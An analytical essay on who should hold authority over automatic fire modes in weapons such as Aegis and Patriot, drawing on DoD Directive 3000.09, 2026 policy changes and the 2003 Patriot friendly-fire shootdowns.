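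These accounts describe no requirement for the air defense commander to approve another ship's statements, but they don't rule out other kinds of control. Senior commanders issue rules of engagement and could presumably order ships to keep Auto-Special off. Battle orders must also cover support for embarked commanders under a series of fleet instructions. The instructions' numbers begin with C, which normally marks a Navy document as confidential, so they might contain restrictions that the public slides omit.

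Another unit can also affect automatic fire by changing a track's identity over the data link, without anyone editing or reapproving the statement. Track C stops qualifying if its identity changes from unknown to friend, and a friendly track may start to qualify if its identity changes to hostile. A headquarters that controlled identities could therefore widen or narrow automatic fire throughout the group, somewhat as an Army headquarters could by changing Patriot's weapons control status.

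A ship captain's authority may not have an exact counterpart at the Aegis missile defense site in Romania. Druggan said that NATO has command and control of the site, and that the officer in charge, who has the same rank as a destroyer's commander, must be ready to respond to NATO.

The evidence still best supports the view that the captain holds authority over Auto-Special. This view rests mostly on Galluch's interview with Scharre. It fits Druggan's statement that the commanding officer is accountable for every weapon that leaves the ship, but neither source is a regulation.

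The captain is quite experienced but commands only a single ship. Galluch had served 18 years, including tours on three other Aegis ships, before taking command of the destroyer Ramage. Scharre contrasts this with the first Patriot fratricide, in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision. The captain is also aboard, so the crew can ask for a decision in a few words, while a Patriot crew would need a working link to reach a brigade commander. This makes it much easier to reserve authority to a ship's captain than to a distant headquarters. It also means the Navy's experience provides little evidence on whether a distant headquarters could answer in time.

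### The firing-inhibit switch

The Fire Inhibit Switch is a hardware safeguard, so an active Auto-Special statement, even a badly written one, cannot launch anything while the switch is off. Inserting the switch's key turns on a red light, and turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. While the light is red or the key is removed, no voltage can reach the missiles to launch them.

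In the demonstration Scharre watched, the key stayed at red after the crew activated Auto-Special. The tactical action officer turned it to green only after a simulated threat appeared and Galluch gave the order, then turned it back to red after the missiles launched. A person still acted before the launch, even though Auto-Special requires no order to fire. Using Auto-Special this way against one target is not very different from a human ordering the shot.

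A mass attack would probably change that, because an officer who kept turning the key back to red would block shots at the next missiles. If the key stays at green, the ship fires at every qualifying track, including the fighter, track C. Turning it to red to protect the fighter would also stop the ship from firing at the eight cruise missiles. The crew could instead correct the fighter's identity before the launch or destroy the interceptor in flight, as Galluch's team did in the simulator. An interceptor averaging 2,000 knots (another round number) would reach track C in about 27 seconds, so the crew would have to act quickly.

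The switch also lets the crew test its statements. When a ship arrives in its operating area, the crew activates them with the key at red or removed and checks whether anything in the local environment would have caused a launch. Such a test might reveal radar clutter. In the Red Sea, according to the former destroyer commander interviewed by Ziezulewicz, clutter can look like an object racing toward the ship at 780 knots before it vanishes. That would easily meet the invented statement's speed condition.

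If 3,000 independent tracks pass during the test and none qualifies, the true rate of false qualification is below about 3 divided by 3,000, or one in 1,000, with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. The actual evidence would be weaker because many tracks come from the same scheduled flights. The limit would also apply only to traffic like that in the test. Peacetime traffic does not include fighters returning from battle with damaged transponders. It also does not include enemy missiles, so the test cannot be used to estimate how many attackers the statement would miss.

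Scharre credits this careful practice with preventing, for nearly 30 years, a repeat of the 1988 disaster in which the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The record is good evidence for the Navy's practice as a whole, though the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a U.S. Navy fighter in December 2024. It is weak evidence about Auto-Special itself. If ships usually sail with no weapons doctrine active, that mode was off for most of those years.

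### How this differs from one automatic switch

For the invented statement, the requirements for an automatic launch are

$$\text{launch} = A \land T_1 \land T_2 \land T_3 \land T_4 \land T_5 \land G \land \lnot V$$

where $A$ means that the statement is active, $T_1$ to $T_5$ are the five conditions on the track, $G$ means that the key is at green, and $V$ means that a person has vetoed the engagement. The symbol $\land$ means "and," and $\lnot$ means "not." People control $A$, $G$ and $V$. The computer checks $T_1$ to $T_5$ on every track, including the ones that nobody is watching.

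An Aegis captain approves particular numbers together with the action, whereas permission to use Patriot's automatic mode does not fix that system's settings. Lowering the minimum speed on an Aegis ship from 500 knots to 450 creates a new statement, which the captain must approve again. Scharre instead contrasts the rules that an Aegis crew writes for its own mission with Patriot's "handful" of modes, whose rules the designers wrote years beforehand. That contrast is a little too neat, because Patriot units could adjust many settings in 1987.

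The conditional rule under examination relies on someone to notice a failed condition and turn automatic mode off. Doctrine statements solve this problem because the computer doesn't automatically engage a track that fails a condition. No one has to send a message up the chain of command, and automatic fire remains available against the tracks that qualify.

But the computer does not check whether the statement still suits the situation. If the ship moves from open ocean into a strait full of airliners and friendly fighters, the computer keeps applying the same five conditions. The captain has to realize that the numbers have become dangerous and deactivate the statement. The captain's permission depends on the traffic, so a person must monitor it unless someone has written that condition into a rule.

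### Which limits of a learned recognizer could become conditions

A designer could build something like a doctrine statement around a learned recognizer, so that the weapon fires automatically only inside the recognizer's validated envelope. Hyer and colleagues' requirement is a good first filter, since a limit can become a condition only if the weapon can measure it. For drones that recognize vehicles in radar images, the limits sort roughly as follows:

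| Limit on the envelope | What the software could check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look-down angle between 15 and 17 degrees | The drone's height and its distance from the target | Little, if navigation works |
| Same sensor settings and software as in testing | The system's own status data | Faults that the system does not detect |
| Ground of a type included in testing | Position on a map of approved areas | Snow, floods, ruins and other changes since the mapping |
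| No jamming | Unusual noise in the radar signal | Deception that imitates a normal signal |
| Only vehicle types in the library | Nothing reliable | New vehicles, and known ones in disguise |

The first two limits could go into a statement almost as easily as speed and altitude. The map is a fairly good substitute for ground type. It would have worked for the company that moved from farmland into an untested town, because the drones would stop qualifying at the edge of the approved area. But it would not show that the farmland itself had changed.

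Ships' surroundings also affect their radar. Hyer and colleagues describe how layers of air can trap radar energy near the sea and carry it past the horizon, sometimes extending detection and sometimes hiding nearby targets behind echoes from distant land. Waves and wet or snow-covered ground alter the echoes too. These conditions affect how reliable the ship's measurements are, but they aren't features of a particular track, so a target's speed and altitude don't reveal them. A crew can measure some of them separately.

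The limit on vehicle types is the hardest to check. If a recognizer can output only ten known types, it will label an eleventh type as one of those ten, so a condition that the target "is a type in the library" would always appear to be true. The recognizer's confidence score may not reveal the error, because such scores can stay high on unfamiliar data. Someone would have to judge from intelligence reports whether new vehicles had arrived, and that judgment could remain with a senior commander.

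Even a plainly written condition can depend on learned software. Druggan said in 2021 that engineers had used machine learning on archived test data to improve the specifications and algorithms Aegis uses to distinguish objects in a ballistic missile attack. He also said that ships with one recent version of Aegis were receiving two significant upgrades a year. If an upgrade changes how the software assigns an identity or a threat type, a statement can cover different targets even if its wording stays the same. An approval for a learned recognizer should therefore name the software version and lapse after an upgrade until someone has repeated the tests.

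The crew can catch some mistakes that the written conditions miss by correcting identities, keeping the key at red and destroying the ship's own missiles in flight. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the argument that Aegis already sets a precedent for weapons that hunt without supervision. The true equivalent, he says, would be to set a ship to Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have everyone get off. A drone that has lost its radio link is in much the same position, because only its written conditions can stop it from firing at track C.

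## Directives and proposals for weapons that use machine learning

Under U.S. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, very senior officials decide whether the military may develop and field a given type of autonomous weapon. Commanders decide who may then switch the weapon to automatic mode. In 2026 the president ordered another revision, and the Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare. As far as the public documents show, neither step moves authority over automatic modes to a different echelon. A separate memo on defense against drones may make it harder for a senior commander to refuse a request.

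### How the directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator does. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is "operator-supervised" if people can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot and Aegis are operator-supervised autonomous systems when their automatic modes are on.

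Drones with learned recognizers can be semi-autonomous or autonomous weapons, even with identical software, depending on the order they are given. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Drones that a company commander sends against a column a scout has just reported are therefore working as semi-autonomous weapons. They are working as autonomous weapons if the order is to attack any vehicle of a listed type in a valley.

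*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security commentary, describes a scenario in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. The operator's target selection has arguably lapsed during the flight, and the directive does not settle who may renew it.

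The directive controls these weapons through three kinds of decision:

| Decision | Who makes it | On what conditions | Who checks | If a condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop and field a type of weapon | Three senior Pentagon officials at each of two reviews | Sound design, realistic tests, training, legal review | The same officials, with advice from a working group | A substantially changed weapon needs new reviews |
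| Use the weapon in an operation | Commanders, with no echelon named for choosing the mode | Use must match the weapon's testing, training and approval | Combatant commanders; the service that owns the weapon monitors for changes | More testing where needed, but no rule on suspending use meanwhile |
| Continue an engagement | The operator, within the commander's intentions | Limits on time, area and other circumstances | The weapon itself | The weapon stops or gets operator input |

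### Senior approval of a weapon type

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. At the earlier review, the reviewers look mainly at the design and test plans. Before fielding, they need test results, including how the weapon performed under realistic conditions against an enemy taking countermeasures. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

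A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The approved conditions roughly amount to a validated envelope for a whole type of weapon, and Pentagon officials have the authority to extend it.

The directive does not quantify "substantially," which is a problem for learned recognizers. The radar network described earlier misclassified most images from new scenes, even though the types of vehicle were the same. If the approved environment is described only as "open country," a move to new fields might not seem to require another review.

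Some weapons skip the senior reviews altogether, although they still go through ordinary testing and approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming

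The two exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery guarding an air base and an Aegis ship defending itself seem to fit the exemption for occupied bases and ships. A new base-defense gun that uses machine learning to recognize targets could fit it too. The senior reviewers therefore need not examine this class of system, even though its automatic mode has shot down friendly aircraft.

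Read literally, the same exemption covers automatic fire only if the attack is time-critical or large enough to saturate the defense. A lone, slow aircraft that leaves the crew several minutes to decide would hardly qualify. Combatant commanders, who run all U.S. forces in a region or field of activity, must make sure that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside its exemption without the senior officials' approval. These provisions come closer to a published rule on automatic mode than anything in the Patriot manuals, though a crew would still need to know which attacks meet the condition.

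The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition of the directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews. Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Limits on a single engagement

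Under the 2023 text, tests and training must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) mentioned only time in this clause, but used the stronger word "ensure."

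Suppose a company commander sends drones into a five-kilometer square of countryside for 30 minutes. If a drone is chasing a truck that crosses the edge of the square, the drone must break off the chase or ask for instructions. But if the square contains a kind of town that never appeared in testing, the limit does not keep the drone away, because a drone over the town is still within the time and area the commander intended. The clause ties the weapon to what people intend, and they may well intend to use it in conditions for which it was not validated. The commander would also have to restrict the drones to a map of approved ground.

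When a limit fails, the directive's default is for the weapon to stop or request the operator's input, which is much like returning to semiautomatic mode. In this respect the directive is better than the rule under examination, which leaves the drones firing until somebody turns automatic mode off. But the operator may know less about the tests than anyone else in the chain, and can satisfy the clause by simply approving the engagement.

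A drone that has lost its link can't get further instructions from an operator, so it has to stop if it reaches a limit, but it may go on fighting for some time without reaching one. The 2012 edition of the directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from starting to choose their own targets if communications failed. The 2023 edition drops that rule, but its definitions still have much of the same effect, because a drone that starts to choose targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and therefore needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. Once officials have approved such a mode, though, the directive does not forbid designers from having a lost link trigger it.

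### What the directive asks of field commanders

Combatant commanders must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, training and approval. If they interpreted "testing" strictly, this duty alone would restrict a learned recognizer to the conditions under which it was validated.

A combatant commander may be responsible for operations across an entire continent and has to delegate, but the directive does not specify who decides whether a particular town resembles those used in testing. It could be a brigade, a company or a drone operator. The directive requires "appropriate care" from everyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapons, without assigning a rank to any of those roles.

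If the Pentagon has approved a weapon such as a drone only for semi-autonomous use, commanders at every echelon in the field need permission from the senior officials to use it autonomously, unless the use falls under an exemption.

A unit could breach that restriction without changing any software. If only a written procedure keeps a weapon semi-autonomous, whoever can rewrite the procedure can change the mode. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defense company. The drones can find and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to engage.

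The service that owns a weapon also has to monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Before fielding, officials verify that someone is watching for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use." This is effectively a condition monitor, but a warning leads to more testing, which could take months. The directive does not require anyone to take the weapon out of automatic mode in the meantime, or to tell the company commander whose drones are in the air.

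Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop." But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and it sets out how to approve weapons that need no operator after activation. The Congressional Research Service explains that such judgment can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On that reading, the decision to switch on automatic mode may be the last human judgment before a launch.

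The wording of allied standards is similarly open and doesn't settle whether a brigade may let a company authorize automatic engagement. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight," from Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence policy whose current version dates from November 2024. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care."

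### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the secretary of war until September 3, 90 days later, to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. ("Department of War" has been a second name for the Defense Department since September 2025.) No new edition seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest available. The secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but that notice could easily stay out of public view. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

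It gives only general guidance on what the update should contain, saying that the Pentagon should adopt AI deliberately, in ways that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." A new edition could satisfy this by naming the echelon that may authorize automatic engagement modes, or just by repeating that commanders are responsible.

The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and robust. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions," which are what a validated envelope describes. Robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions." If an army built recognizers that could cope with unfamiliar ground, it would have less need for a rule that keeps them on familiar ground. But the radar results give little reason to skip the rule in the meantime, and a commander can't tell from the word "robust" how far outside the envelope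 a recognizer still works.

Another clause limits who can act as the condition monitor by requiring the government to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend. A supplier that discovered its recognizer failed on snow could therefore warn the Pentagon, but presumably could not remotely switch off the automatic mode on its own.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that the existing text was written to adapt to new technology and that he was not very worried about an update. He saw more value in a law that would make human judgment central to decisions about using force.

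The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defense bill would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need a means for operators to intervene, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures and near misses.

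The repository may be the most useful part of the draft for whoever authorizes an automatic mode. Testers knew before 2003 that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the crews did not. A shared record would help only if it reached the people making the decision. The reported provisions assign responsibility to "commanders and operators" together, so, like the directive, they do not specify an echelon. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

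### The new command and the counter-drone guidance

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it mainly as a response to slow purchasing. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners intend to consult Congress by the end of December on acquisition authority and "service-like" powers, normally those to organize, train and equip forces. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned capabilities quickly.

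None of the reported tasks transfers the right to order a shot or to switch on an automatic mode, but that could change as the plans develop. According to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," and the Senate committee's separate plan for a robotics command includes operational employment among the command's tasks. If the new headquarters becomes a full combatant command, its commander would presumably have the same duty as other combatant commanders to keep each weapon's use consistent with its testing. Such a headquarters might know the test results better than a regional one does, but it would probably be further from the fighting.

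The name could be confused with that of a smaller organization. Seapower's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that U.S. Southern Command, which is responsible for Latin America and the Caribbean, has set up its own Autonomous Warfare Command to employ unmanned systems. Creating a drone unit within an existing regional command does not by itself change which level of command authorizes the drones' modes.

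In a memo of November 5, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon-led task force on drone defense. The memo's larger aim is to speed up approvals for buying and fielding these weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The reported instructions put more pressure on approving officials not to refuse requests, but they do not move approval to a lower echelon.

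Suppose a base asks to run a counter-drone gun in automatic mode, and its headquarters refuses because no test included light aircraft from the airfield next door. Under this guidance, the refusal would probably be recorded as a risk. Vincent describes no matching entry for an approval that endangers the light aircraft. Delay does cause harm, and an office that never has to account for that harm will probably delay too much. But if the record shows only one kind of error, officials will learn to avoid that kind. A senior commander responsible for withholding automatic mode outside the validated envelope has to be able to refuse, sometimes for weeks, while testing is done.

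### Writing the permission down in advance

Kate Devitt's proposal in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) is the closest to a conditional rule. She suggests an "advance control directive," in which a commander records beforehand what an autonomous system may do and within what limits. She models it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients set out the treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. A commander may be unable to decide because the fighting moves too fast or lasts longer than anyone can stay attentive.

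For the radar drones, a brigade commander might authorize a company in writing to use automatic mode until 6 p.m., over the farmland marked on a map, with the radar pointed down at 15 to 17 degrees. The document could also settle questions that the Patriot manuals leave open, for example by requiring that a drone stop firing and return if it loses its link. Because the document has a date and a name on it, investigators could later work out whether the commander set bad limits or the company ignored good ones.

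The medical comparison also shows why directives are hard to apply. Doctors and relatives have to compare a patient's directive with the patient's condition and argue about what the patient would have wanted in circumstances the patient didn't foresee. The company needs someone in that role, with enough time during the fight to notice that the farmland has flooded.

Withdrawing permission raises a similar problem. Patients can normally change their instructions while they can make decisions, but a brigade commander who wants to withdraw permission needs a working link to the company, and the company may need one to the drones. An expiry time helps because permission then ends without anyone sending a message. A shorter period limits the damage from a bad permission but makes it more likely that permission will run out during an attack.

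### The case for giving small units the authority

The argument for delegating authority to lower ranks starts with the number and speed of engagements. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that Russia launched roughly 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025. That averages about 170 a day. If 170 arrived within four hours, one senior officer who had to approve every shot would have about 85 seconds for each.

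This is a strong reason not to reserve engagement authority for a distant headquarters, but a much weaker reason to delegate mode authority. An officer could spend an hour before the raid deciding whether to allow automatic fire, and that would still take far less time than the 170 approvals.

Broken communications are a reason to let small units keep authority over automatic modes. CSIS points out that most unmanned systems still depend on a continuous link, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. The same causes can separate a small unit from its headquarters. A Marine platoon on a remote island, for example, might have an automatic gun for shooting down drones, with permission to use automatic mode only in clear weather. Fog comes in while jamming has cut off the battalion. If authority over the mode then returns to the battalion, the platoon can't reach anyone who may allow automatic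 fire. The Marines have to operate the gun manually or break the rule, and the enemy has a strong reason to attack at that moment.

The platoon can also see things that the battalion can't, such as fog and whether fishing boats or friendly helicopters are nearby. But it is unlikely to know how the recognizer performed in fog during testing, or whether anyone tested it in fog. Each echelon has only part of the knowledge needed to judge the condition, so moving the whole decision down loses about as much knowledge as moving it up. Sending the test results down along with the authority would help, if the testers could put them in a form that a lieutenant can use under pressure.

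Turning automatic mode off need not require the same permission as turning it on. A battalion could reserve the decision to allow the mode but let any Marine at the console stop it, since stopping it requires only a suspicion that something is wrong, not knowledge of the tests. However, an unnecessary stop could let an attacker through, and this arrangement doesn't help the platoon in the fog, which needs permission to continue.

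CSIS also argues that Russia learns from every engagement its autonomous weapons fight while the United States deliberates. It proposes experimenting with these systems in American training and exercises, and systematically evaluating where they fail as the military gives them more autonomy. That would widen the range of conditions in which the weapons have been validated without giving small units any new authority in combat.

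## What happened in combat when authority was held low, moved up or withdrawn

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders twice changed the rules on who could fire Patriot missiles. At first, battery crews could fire in self-defense on their own judgment, and one crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby until ordered to ready them. Ten days after the Tornado's loss, a battalion officer gave that order, and two missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Air Force then barred batteries from firing without its specific approval, and no more Patriots were fired during the invasion.

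Moving the decision from the battery up to the battalion did not prevent the second shootdown. Giving it to a more experienced officer may not be enough either. The captains of two Aegis cruisers, USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024, also fired at aircraft that their crews had misidentified. Of the four shootdowns, only Patriot's shootdown of the F/A-18 clearly involved automatic fire.

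| Aircraft | Who decided | Engagement mode | What the decision-maker wrongly believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, July 1988 | Captain of the Vincennes | Unclear, but the captain ordered the shot | An Iranian fighter was approaching |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot battery crew | Probably semiautomatic | A radar-homing missile was approaching |
| U.S. F/A-18, April 2003 | Patriot battalion officer | Automatic against ballistic missiles | A ballistic missile was approaching |
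| U.S. Super Hornet, December 2024 | Captain of the Gettysburg | Unclear, but the captain decided to shoot | An anti-ship cruise missile was approaching |

### A battery crew with a minute to decide

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated how Patriot performed in the invasion. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The United States deployed up to 40 batteries, and four coalition partners deployed 22 more.

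The board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that crews had learned to trust the software. The board thought this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's attacks were light. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for every missile engaged.

Most of the evidence suggests that a person, not the computer, decided to fire at the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry, describes a crew that had about a minute to decide whether to engage. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) states more explicitly that the battery was in semiautomatic mode and an operator approved the shot.

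However, according to *Army of None*, the Army ordered units to require human approval against anti-radiation missiles only after the Tornado's loss, so other batteries may well have been using automatic mode against them. "Largely automatic" seems to describe how Patriot units generally worked, including how readily crews accepted the computer's output, but probably not this battery's setting that night.

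The Tornado was returning from Iraq in the early hours of March 23 and had just begun its descent toward an air base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the radar. The crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe query, received no reply and fired. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire without anyone's permission, presumably because a battery under attack from such a missile has no time to ask.

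This battery would have had trouble asking anyway, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States and it could reach its battalion only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. According to *Army of None*, the lieutenant in charge did radio other Patriot units to ask whether they saw the missile. None did, but their radars may have been in the wrong places to see it.

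In effect, the crew had a conditional permission. It could fire if a track met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and did not answer as a friend. Both conditions held that night, but neither was good evidence of an attack:

- The classification criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, which made them very broad. The British inquiry thought they should have matched the weapons that Iraq was known to have.
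- The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit display did not reveal. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft were using.

The lieutenant could hardly have fixed any of this in a minute, but people with authority over the software settings, the rules of engagement and the distribution of codes could have fixed much of it before the war. U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defense and within the rules, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The finding favors the crew, but it also means that the rules permitted the shot.

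If the battery was in semiautomatic mode, reserving automatic mode for a senior commander would not have saved the Tornado. Waiting longer to fire might have, because the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the target really is a missile, and Patriot crews had trained to engage early.

Taking authority away from this crew would also have had a drawback. The lieutenant stayed on duty, and the next night the same battery shot down a real ballistic missile. *Army of None* credits the battery with 45% of the war's successful ballistic missile engagements, which would be four of the nine. The same people, with the same training, performed well against the targets the system was deployed to stop, but badly when it misidentified a target.

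Automatic mode may have played a larger part in another incident a day or two later, when a U.S. F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar and disabled it without hurting anyone. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as hostile. This press account was published before the official inquiries finished, so it is weaker evidence than the British findings. If it is right, nobody was at the console to stop an automatic launch. A rule could easily require a crew at the console, but it would need an exception or a shutdown procedure for crews under attack.

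### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army required human approval for shots at anti-radiation missiles and put launchers on standby, so batteries could track targets but not fire. Batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before an engagement.

How much of a second look they got depended on how the computer classified the target:

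| Computer's classification | What people had to do before a launch |
|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | Order the launchers ready, then approve the shot |
| Ballistic missile | Order the launchers ready |

Against a ballistic missile, the order to get ready was also the last human decision before firing. It worked much like turning the firing key to green on an Aegis ship with Auto-Special active, but everyone in the room at the Aegis demonstration understood that turning the key would release a missile. A Patriot officer could easily have taken "bring your launchers to ready" as a preparatory step, which is what the words normally mean.

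The order came on April 2, as Patriot units were supporting the advance on Baghdad. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's account. A battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's coordination center, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops the battery was defending. Each report made the other units more confident that the track was a missile.

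Accounts differ on what the battalion's tactical director intended next. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare and had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The Washington Post reports that the center ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News story, quotes the investigators' summary more closely, reporting that the center ordered the battery "to launch status," which violated the procedures for obtaining that status, and that two missiles launched. That wording fits Hawley's version fairly well, but the summary also describes staff who believed they had to launch an interceptor quickly, which fits the Post's.

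The difference matters for anyone designing a similar rule. If Hawley is right, nobody took the second look, because the order that should have started it fired the missiles instead. A clearer command, or a display of the current mode beside the control that readies the launchers, might have prevented the shot. If the center did mean to fire, people at a higher level looked at the track and believed it, so better wording would not have helped.

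The battalion had more authority than its batteries but little independent information with which to doubt the track, since its center relied on what they sent. According to *Army of None*, the false missile track described earlier, which drew the interceptors toward the F/A-18, probably came from interference between nearby Patriot radars. If so, two batteries could have been wrong for the same reason, and their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

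*Army of None* adds that the F/A-18 was transmitting its friendly code and that the radar showed it as an aircraft. This did not protect the pilot, because the computer was engaging a different track that matched nothing in the sky. According to Central Command's summary, however, operators mistook the jet itself for a missile. In either version, a rule against firing at identified friends would not have stopped the launch.

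The crew could in principle still have destroyed the interceptors in flight. But Navy officials told the pilot's father that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after the pilot saw them launch. In that time, someone would have had to notice the launch, doubt the track and send the destruct command. An Army board nevertheless recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias. By December 2004, Central Command had decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

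Some people in the Army may have had reason to suspect the ballistic missile tracks earlier. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had traveled with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared as enemy missiles on a Patriot unit's radars in Jordan, and that nobody had alerted other crews. If this single station's report is correct, whoever decided to keep engaging ballistic missiles automatically after the Tornado's loss probably lacked the most relevant evidence. The precautions taken after that loss dealt with the error that caused it, but not with the one the unit in Jordan had already seen.

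### No shot without the Air Force

Patriot units operated under Air Force control, so the Air Force could change their permissions directly. After the F/A-18's loss, it barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot. In Hawley's judgment, this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval.

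The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* covers a report by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which was responsible for protecting American ground forces from air attack. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that detecting and classifying a missile takes 20 seconds and each message between units takes 10. A request has to go from the battery to the battalion and on to the Air Force, and the answer has to come back the same way, so the four messages take 40 seconds. That leaves 30 seconds for the controller to judge the track and for the crew to fire. One repeated message or one question from the controller would use up much of that time.

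The controller might also have had little information to judge by. The Defense Science Board found that American air defense systems were far less well linked, and far less able to match one another's tracks, than commanders assumed. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, and even that was sometimes weak. An Air Force controller could add useful information, such as where friendly aircraft were due to fly, but only if it could be matched to the battery's track in time.

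The withdrawal of engagement authority also ruled out automatic mode in practice, because a battery that must wait for approval of each shot cannot let its computer fire automatically. This is much stricter than reserving only the authority to approve automatic mode.

No Patriot launched again during the invasion, so there were no more Patriot fratricides under the new arrangement. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Those weeks therefore provide almost no evidence on whether the Air Force could have approved a necessary shot in time. Hawley believes it usually could not, and his knowledge of engagement timelines is a good reason to take that view seriously.

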